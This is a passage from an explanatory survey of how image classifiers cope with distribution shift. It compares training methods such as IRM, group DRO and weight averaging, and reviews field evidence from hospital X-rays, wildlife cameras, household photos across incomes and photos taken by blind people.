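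The large gains show that a network trained on such distortions could still recognise most of the distorted pictures. The difference between the "before" and "after" columns is therefore a rough measure of what the network had not learned in pretraining. It was largest for the vertical lines and the pasted patches, and small for the checkerboard.

Averaged over all six distortions, the best network scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. The networks' lead over people came from the distortions in the last three rows; on the other three, people and the best networks scored about the same. At the highest severity, the shapes and patches cover over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks were using the parts of the background that were still visible. The leading networks had also been trained partly by filling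 in hidden parts of images, which is good practice for recognising covered objects.

Li and colleagues designed the distortions to be rare on the web, but LAION probably contains some pictures like those in the first and third rows, because photo mosaics and "glitch art" are both popular online. Coping with unfamiliar damage to an image also differs from recognising objects in an unfamiliar style or from an unfamiliar angle.

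### What closed training sets hide

All the pruning experiments used open collections, and their results needn't apply exactly to models trained on other data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues list two CLIP models of the same design, each trained on about 400 million pairs. OpenAI trained one on its private collection, and the other comes from LAION-400M:

| Test set | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
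|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 43.9% |

The models trained on LAION and on OpenAI's collection are equally accurate on ImageNet, but the LAION model is 7 points better on sketches and the OpenAI model is 10 points better on ImageNet-A. A plausible reason is that LAION has more drawings and OpenAI's collection has more photographs like those in ImageNet-A, but checking this would require access to both collections.

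Outsiders can roughly estimate how common a concept is in a private collection. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across their web collections (from 0.63 to 0.97), so a concept that is rare in LAION is probably rare in a private collection too. Models trained on closed data also did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. But outsiders can't tell from these estimates how many of a company's pictures of cows are drawings, or how many show the animal from above, and they can't remove those pictures and retrain the model. The high scores that Meta reports for its 2025 Perception Encoder on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A therefore have the same two possible explanations as CLIP's scores in 2021.

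New test images help only partly. Photographs taken after a model's training data were collected can't be copies of anything in that data, which is why Radford and colleagues could rule out overlap with ObjectNet. But the new photographs may still come from a region of image space that the training data cover thoroughly. Published tests also become less reliable over time, because anyone can add them to the next training set. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers of a closed model have complied.

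## Comparisons of training methods

More varied training images can make a classifier transfer better, but teams often can't get them. Researchers have therefore proposed many training methods meant to improve transfer from the same data.

Training images may come from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, which researchers call environments or domains. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images and ignores which environment each one came from. Many specialised methods use this information, on the assumption that a cue whose reliability varies between training environments may fail in a new one.

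### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns this assumption into a training objective. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but not equally strong, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the classifier into features Φ, which the network computes from the image, and a final step w, which turns the features into a label. It searches for features for which the same w is the best final step in every environment, and among these it selects the features with the lowest total loss.

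Checking this condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every training step. The practical version fixes w at 1, as a number that multiplies the scores, and adds a penalty if a different multiplier would suit some environment better. The quantity to minimise is

Σ over environments e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

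The main image test was Colored MNIST, in which a classifier must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing.

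The colour classifier with the lowest average loss makes its predictions with 85% confidence. That is too high for one training environment and too low for the other, so the slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087. They cancel in the average, so ordinary training leaves the classifier unchanged. The penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.015. A classifier that uses only the digit has no penalty but a higher total loss, 1.12 against 0.85. The colour classifier still has the lower objective at λ = 10 (1.00 against 1.12), but the digit classifier has the lower one at λ = 100 (1.12 against 2.35). The method therefore depends on a good choice of λ.

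Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that invariance extends to new environments covers only linear models and requires many varied training environments. For d input dimensions and features of rank r, it requires more than d − r + d/r environments, which is more than 100 when d is 100 and r is 10. In their experiments, two environments were often enough.

Elan Rosenfeld and others set out the main objections in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Even a linear model can fail if it is trained on too few environments for the number of misleading features. For example, the ground and the sky might both help predict the animal, with equal noise. If the ground has a strength of 2 in one training environment and 4 in the other, and the sky has 4 and then 2, neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 6 in both. A classifier that adds the two cues therefore satisfies the invariance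 condition, but it fails in a new environment where both strengths are −3.

Their objection for nonlinear networks is more serious. A network can rely on the animal alone for nearly all the training images, incur almost no penalty, and still behave like an ordinarily trained network on images far from the training set. The penalty, like the loss, depends only on the training images, so it can't exclude every rule that works badly on drawings.

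### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest average loss of any group of training images. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who made the Waterbirds dataset, proposed a version for deep networks. Each training step computes the loss ℓ for every group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the network to lower the weighted loss. With η = 1, two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2 would get new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights change gradually.

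The result depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% to 90% of the time under any weighting, compared with 75% for the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that, under mild conditions, a worst-environment solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses.

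If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, a classifier that uses only colour gets every image wrong in two of them, so group DRO has to train the classifier to use the digit. But this requires knowing the shortcut in advance and labelling it in the training images. A large network can also fit every training image almost perfectly, which leaves no group with a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with stronger limits on the network's parameters or with early stopping.

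### DomainBed

Most of these methods were introduced with experiments in which they beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that differences in networks and tuning explained many of the gains. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a shared test of nine algorithms, including ordinary training, IRM and group DRO. Four of the others try to match the distributions of features across environments.

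DomainBed has seven datasets. One contains coloured digits, one contains rotated digits, and one contains pictures from wildlife cameras. The others are VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which show the same classes in different styles. Each run trains on all but one environment and tests on the one left out. The study trained each algorithm with 20 random choices of settings such as λ and repeated the whole process to give three runs, with 45,900 networks in total.

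Choosing one of the 20 networks is then difficult without images from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They compared three rules, which select for accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, on each training environment when it is left out in turn, or on images from the hidden environment. They don't consider the last rule a valid test, but it indicates how much a better choice could improve accuracy.

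| Method | Held-out training images | One environment left out | Hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL (matches feature averages and covariances) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD (matches whole feature distributions) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared specialised methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. Under each rule for choosing among trained models, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. The paper's ordinary training also beat the best published results found for comparison on four datasets, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. The paper attributes this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and notes that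 these might also improve the specialised methods.

IRM's small lead under the last rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%. When the choice was based on held-out training images, the lead on Colored MNIST disappeared as well (51.8% against 52.0%). Networks that use colour do better on those images, so choosing by accuracy on them tends to select a λ that is too small.

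### Later comparisons and generative classifiers

Later work mostly supports this result, although the OoD-Bench comparison showed that it depends on the kind of shift. Published figures should also be treated with caution. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's public code doesn't reproduce its published results because it tries different settings from the ones used to produce them.

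Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared ordinary training with three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and with generative classifiers. They trained all the networks from scratch, without shortcut labels, and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the bird and face images, accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital, and worst-region accuracy on satellite images from later years.

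| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA faces | Camelyon17 tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% | 66.3% | 31.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| Balanced classes | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both train a second network with more weight on the images that a first network classifies poorly. They improved results on the satellite images but worsened them on the faces and tissue. Balancing the classes helped only on the faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the training set has very few blond men.

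An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, whereas a generative classifier learns the probability of an image given a label, p(x | y), and chooses the label with the highest p(x | y) · p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models as generative classifiers. To classify a picture, their program adds random noise to it, has the model predict the noise once for each class, and picks the class with the smallest average error. For example, if the average error is 0.210 for "cow" and 0.214 for "camel", the program picks "cow".

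Generative training may help because an ordinary classifier can stop learning once it gets the right answer from the background, while a generative classifier models the whole image and so also has to learn the animal. In a related experiment on text, the training signal from typical examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one. Making the ordinary image classifiers larger didn't close the gap with the generative ones.

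Some of the advantage may come from the pretrained network that compressed the images given to the diffusion models. With a simple compression fitted only to the training set, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds but rose to 93.8% on Camelyon17. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, the generative classifiers lie on the same trend line as the ordinary ones, so they have no effective robustness there and are also better on familiar images. On the faces, they lie above the line.

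A further limitation is that most practical classifiers start from a pretrained network. In one preliminary test on the faces, pretraining on ImageNet helped the ordinary classifier but left most of the gap in place. Generative classifiers are also very slow. The program tries 100 samples of noise per class, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 100,000 runs of the network for each picture.

### Artificial variation

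Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as crops, mirror images or recoloured versions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features. Randomly changing the colours, for example, stops colour from predicting the label, so the network learns not to use it. This improves transfer if the removed feature would have caused errors in the new environment.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes seldom carried over to natural shifts, but *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, found that augmentation and larger networks could both improve results on natural shifts. Their own augmentation method outperformed networks pretrained on 1,000 times as much labelled data.

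The two studies emphasise different shifts. Taori and colleagues relied heavily on new photographs, whose colours and textures are much like those in the training set. Hendrycks and others added changes of style, blur and camera operation, which alter texture and fine detail. In their tests, augmentation helped consistently only with shifts of this kind, and no method helped with every shift. Augmentation did not help with changes of geographic location, presumably because changing an image's colours or blurring it does not reproduce the differences between, say, French and Thai houses.

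The studies also measure success differently. If a larger network gains five points on shifted images, Hendrycks and others would count that as an improvement, even if the gain is only what the usual trend line predicts from the network's accuracy on standard images. Taori and colleagues emphasise effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond that prediction, and by this measure the network still scores zero.

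### Networks that respect rotation

Designers can build the handling of rotation into a network's architecture instead of training the network on rotated pictures. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) modifies a modern convolutional network to apply each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, with shared parameters. Turning the picture by 90 degrees then only rearranges the network's internal features in a known way, a property called equivariance.

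When they trained from scratch on nine datasets, the modified network was on average 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the original, with a sixth of the parameters. Its advantage shrank as the number of training images N grew, roughly as

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72 · log₁₀ N.

This gives 13.9 points for 10,000 images, 4.1 for 100,000 and none for about 267,000. After pretraining on ImageNet, the modified network was 2.8 points worse than the original.

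The results above are in-distribution, but Hölzl and colleagues also tested several shifts. When networks trained from scratch on one collection of pet images classified dogs from another, the modified network led by 15.3 points, compared with 15.2 on the original collection. Its lead was 1.8 points on familiar tissue images and 2.3 on shifted ones, and 2.7 points on familiar scenes and 1.5 on shifted ones. Equivariance seems to have helped the network learn from few images, without giving it much extra advantage under shift. Among pretrained networks, the unmodified one led by 4.5 points on ImageNetV2.

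The modified network was also not much more consistent on rotated pictures. It gave the same answer after a quarter-turn for 69% of pictures, compared with 66% for the original network. Training the original on randomly rotated pictures raised this to 90% but lowered average accuracy by 7.7 points. Most photographs are upright, so random rotation probably removes a useful cue and gives the network more to learn.

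### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on images for a new task. It usually raises accuracy on similar images, but it can damage what the network had learned about other images.

Suppose a pretrained feature responds with a strength of 1 to cows in both photographs and drawings. A new last layer multiplies this response by v, which starts at 0, and the correct score for a cow is 1. The new training set contains only photographs. If training changes only v, v rises to 1 and cows in both kinds of picture get the correct score. If training changes the whole network, v and the response to photographs rise together until their product is 1. With a squared loss and small steps, v ends at 0.79 and the response to photographs at 1.27. The response to drawings stays at 1 because training included no drawings, so a drawn cow scores 0.79.

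Ananya Kumar and others found in 2022 that fine-tuning the whole network gave about 2 percentage points more in-distribution accuracy than training only the last layer, but about 7 points less accuracy on shifted data, averaged over ten datasets. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did better than either. The last layer already suits the pretrained features when training of the whole network begins, so those features change less.

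In the same year, Mitchell Wortsman and others found a way to undo part of the damage afterwards. They averaged each parameter before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

The fine-tuned CLIP model starts from the original's parameters and changes them only a little, so the averaged network's scores are often close to the average of the two models' scores. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Suppose that, for a sketch, the original model scores the right class 3 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. For an ordinary photograph, the original scores the right class 0.5 points below a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores it 4 points above. With α = ½, the right class leads by about 1 point for the sketch and 1.75 points for the photograph.

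"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" averages the weights of a zero-shot model with those of the same model after fine-tuning. This raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, while accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. The gain depends on a starting model that already classifies the shifted images well.

### Adapting to unlabelled test images

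A classifier can also be adjusted after training, using the unlabelled images it is given to classify. One method makes many altered copies of a test image, discards those for which CLIP's predictions have low confidence, and adjusts the numerical representation of the class descriptions to make the predictions for the rest more confident. This relies on confident predictions being mostly right, which can't be checked without labels.

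*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same CLIP model. The table shows the average accuracy of a few of these methods on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, on ten specialised datasets covering subjects such as aircraft and flowers, and on the distortions of ImageNet-C.

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet variants | Specialised datasets | Distortions |
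|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | Representations of the classes | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | A record built from earlier test images | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | Only the answer, by a vote among altered copies | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| DeYO | Layers that rescale the network's internal signals | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

A different method works best for each kind of shift. Noise and blur change the size of the network's internal signals, so rescaling those signals helps. For aircraft and flowers, a record of earlier test images provides information about the classes that a single image can't. TPS also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 3.6 points, so part of the gain on the ImageNet variants isn't specific to shift.

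The quantity and quality of the altered copies mattered more than the amount of optimisation. Taking 20 adjustment steps per image instead of one raised one method's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Using more copies with a single step raised accuracy by a similar amount.

Adaptation can also greatly reduce accuracy. Two of the methods scored below 5% on the distorted images, far worse than CLIP without adaptation. Huang and colleagues took a method that normally resets after each image and removed the resets. Its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and eventually reached about 3%, because early mistakes changed the parameters in ways that caused more mistakes. Resetting the parameters periodically limits this, as does keeping them fixed and storing information from earlier images separately.

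## Evidence from hospitals, wildlife cameras and other places of use

Field studies test classifiers under shifts that occur in real use, but so much changes at once that researchers can seldom attribute a drop in accuracy to one cause.

The published cases are also not a fair sample. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real shifts, and includes only those on which ordinary networks did clearly worse after the shift. It leaves out, for example, a dataset of driving scenes on which networks showed no large drop in performance when recognising objects in new locations. Companies, on the other hand, have little reason to publish the failures of their own products.

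### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on new patients from the same institutions and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

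| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from the other. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

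The AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set is misleading, since the same network reached only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using nothing else in the image, would correctly order 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, and would tie on another 25%. With ties counted as half, its AUC would be 0.86, and Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this.

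A network could easily learn to do the same, because the hospital can be identified from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but on average 73% of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source.

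Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%).

To find out whether networks actually exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% had pneumonia in every set, but the split between the hospitals varied:

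| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal rates raised the score at the familiar hospitals but gave no benefit in Indiana. It is less certain whether they lowered the score there, because the 95% confidence interval for the balanced set runs from 0.645 to 0.819. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest gap in score between familiar and new patients, but also the highest score in Indiana. For a hospital choosing between networks, that score matters more than the gap.

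### COVID-19 X-rays

Early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set of the time. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease. Networks trained on this set did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

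Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the first set also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, so a change in what the labels meant is unlikely to be the cause.

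Swapping the left-right markers of a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray shifted the classifier's prediction for each image towards the class in which its new marker was more common. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, presumably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources of X-rays.

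A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some of them work there too. For example, the networks could detect a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, sex would help predict the disease without being a sign of it in the lungs.

Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before using it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can only find properties that someone tests for, and tests for sharpness and contrast would miss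 a difference in collarbone position.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a network on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national programme. All of them were clear enough to grade, which isn't guaranteed in a clinic.

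For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using a deep learning system. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the Ministry of Public Health, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

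A larger study tested a system during live screening from December 2018 to March 2020. According to *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safeguard.

This is a favourable result from actual use, but accuracy is hard to interpret for an uncommon condition. If 5% of the patients had it, a program that called everyone healthy would be 95% accurate. Bad photographs may also lead to extra referrals instead of errors. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred to a specialist, and an ungradable image was one of the grounds for referral.

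### Wildlife cameras

Biologists leave heat- or motion-triggered cameras in the wild to count animals. In the experiment described at the beginning, the classifier made errors more than twice as often at new locations as at familiar ones. Beery and colleagues found a similar overall mix of species in both groups of locations, so a change in label frequencies probably doesn't explain the extra errors, although the mix differed between individual cameras.

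The cameras took up to five frames each time an animal triggered them, and a biologist would use the clearest one. Beery and colleagues also tried counting a sequence as correct if the network got any frame right. Even then, its error rate was 14.9% at familiar places and 28.7% at new ones.

Even the figure for familiar places is optimistic. The training and test photographs came from alternating days, to avoid the seasonal changes in vegetation and species that a split at a single date would have added. A biologist who trains a network in spring and uses it in autumn faces those changes.

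*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) follows individual cameras over time. A single camera may provide little material for local training. One in the study supplied 1,763 images of 12 classes over 10 intervals, an average of about 15 images per class in each interval.

*WildIng* (2026) examines a larger shift, between the African savanna and the American Southwest. Its African test images are crops that each contain one animal and in which an animal detector was more than 70% confident. This excludes herds and animals the detector missed, so a complete system would perform worse in the field than a classifier does on these crops.

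### Wildlife, tissue and satellite images in WILDS

Three of the WILDS datasets are especially common in research on image classifiers. One has 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 wildlife cameras. Another, Camelyon17, is for detecting tumours in 455,954 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The third has 523,846 satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later.

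| Task | Measure | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Land use in later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the network labels correctly with the share of its labels for that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this score over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

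The satellite comparison is the most informative because both figures come from images of the later years. For the in-distribution figure, Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training set with later images. The network then did much better, so the later images can't simply be harder to classify. For the animals and tumours, the in-distribution figure comes from other images taken at the training locations, so differences in difficulty could contribute to the gap. This is less of a concern for the animals, because the many cameras were divided between the sets at random, whereas the tumour test depends on a single new hospital.

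Shifts can also worsen each other's effects. In the satellite data, differences in accuracy between regions of the world appeared only on images from later years than the training images. In one example, accuracy on these later images was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, which has far fewer training images.

Invariant risk minimisation and group DRO did worse than ordinary training on all three tasks. CORAL scored 1.8 points higher than ordinary training on the animal images but 10.8 points lower on the tumour images. Scores at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs on the tumour data, so small differences there could be due to chance.

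More recent results are better for tissue images than for satellite images. The generative classifiers described in the previous section reached more than 90% accuracy at the new hospital. Part of this improvement may not come from the generative method, since ordinary training in the same comparison also scored 8 points above the WILDS figure. In the worst satellite region, the generative classifiers reached 35.8%, below the 48.6% that Koh and colleagues got by including later images in training.

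### Household objects across countries and incomes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, with each family's monthly income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested the labelling services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a network trained on public data, on its pictures of 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if human judges found that any of the top five labels matched the object.

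All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The systems date from February 2019, so these figures don't describe current products.

Image-recognition services gave a photograph of a bar of soap in Nepal labels that included bread, cheese and spam. Their labels for a British bathroom with a soap dispenser included sink, faucet and, from IBM, soap dispenser. DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to objects that look different from place to place and to objects in unfamiliar settings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Popular training collections have few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, partly because their makers searched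 the web in English.

Some of the measured errors come from how the images are labelled. Dollar Street names certain objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a clay pot that keeps food cool, and a classifier that answers "pot" is marked wrong. The judges all lived in the United States, which may also have affected the scores, though DeVries and colleagues think the effect was small.

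*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares descriptions of the photographs, class by class. Photographs of sofas in poor and rich homes differed most in colour, texture and whether several objects were visible. For kitchen sinks, the main differences were in shape, pose and background. These comparisons show what changes between homes, but a large difference in colour needn't cause errors if the classifier doesn't rely on colour.

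### Photographs by blind people

Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, collected 8,900 photographs that blind people had taken so that sighted people could describe them through a phone service. The photographs show objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and a classifier's answer counted as correct if it named any of the labelled objects in the picture.

The 100 models tested were between 15.7 and 42.3 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. The best model's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. These models predate recent large systems trained on web data, which may do considerably better.

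Blur and bad framing explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. On photographs without quality flaws, the best model was 59.7% accurate, 27 points below its ImageNet score. On flawed photographs it was 51.8% accurate, another 8 points lower. Across all the models, rotation lowered accuracy by about 15 points and blur by about 6. Obstruction seemed to lower it even more, but only 169 photographs had that flaw.

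Bafghi and Gurari used only photographs for which at least two of five written descriptions mentioned one of the classes, so people could recognise the objects. This rule also excludes the photographs that sighted people found hardest, so classifiers probably make more errors in real use than on the test.

Sixty of the models were trained specifically for robustness, for example on altered images. None of them was clearly more accurate on the flawed photographs than the trend line predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. The ten models trained on more data averaged 3.7 points above the trend line. Among 90 of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the artificial distortions of ImageNet-C was associated with only 0.56 extra points on the flawed photographs.

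### Separating the causes

Changed label frequencies can make a classifier almost useless even if it recognises the images as well as before. Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai network to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia. At the NIH, only 1.4% did. Most of this fall is simple arithmetic. The network flagged 57% of healthy patients at Mount Sinai. With the same rate at the NIH, where 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, the share would be

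(0.012 × 0.95) / (0.012 × 0.95 + 0.988 × 0.57) = 2%.

The AUC within one hospital doesn't depend on how common pneumonia is there, so something else must explain the fall from 0.802 to 0.717. The NIH X-rays may look different from Mount Sinai's or show milder disease. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai labelled an X-ray positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

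The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from the experiments that altered pneumonia rates and swapped markers, because each changed only one thing. No comparable experiment exists for the soap in Nepal. The services may have failed because they had never learned what such soap looks like, or because they relied on the sink that usually appears next to soap. The gap for wildlife cameras probably has several causes. Cropping the photographs to the animal halved the gap in percentage points, so the surroundings, or the difficulty of finding a small animal in them, account for part of it. Lighting and camera angle also change between places, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

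### Repairs and local checks

Adding images from the new source to the training set helped wherever Koh and colleagues tried it. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the worst satellite region, 13.7 points on wheat fields in new countries, and 9.9 points on microscope images from new laboratory batches. They kept the training sets about the same size, so the gain came from where the images were taken, not how many there were. The method required many labelled images from the new source, which a single clinic or wildlife camera may not have.

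Some corrections don't require labelled images from the new site. In the tissue experiment described earlier, standardising the colours almost eliminated the drop in accuracy at a new hospital, because staining was the main difference between the hospitals. Nobody has an equally simple correction for cases where the objects themselves differ, such as an unfamiliar kind of soap.

Equalising the pneumonia rates in the training data had a smaller effect. It made the score at the familiar hospitals a reliable guide to the score in Indiana, mainly by lowering the familiar hospitals' score.

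Users can also measure accuracy on a labelled sample of their own images, but for rare conditions the sample must be very large. In Indiana, 3,807 X-rays were too few to distinguish a mediocre detector from a fairly good one. If 1% of X-rays showed pneumonia, a hospital would have to label about 10,000 to find 100 cases, and repeat the check after a change of scanner or patients.
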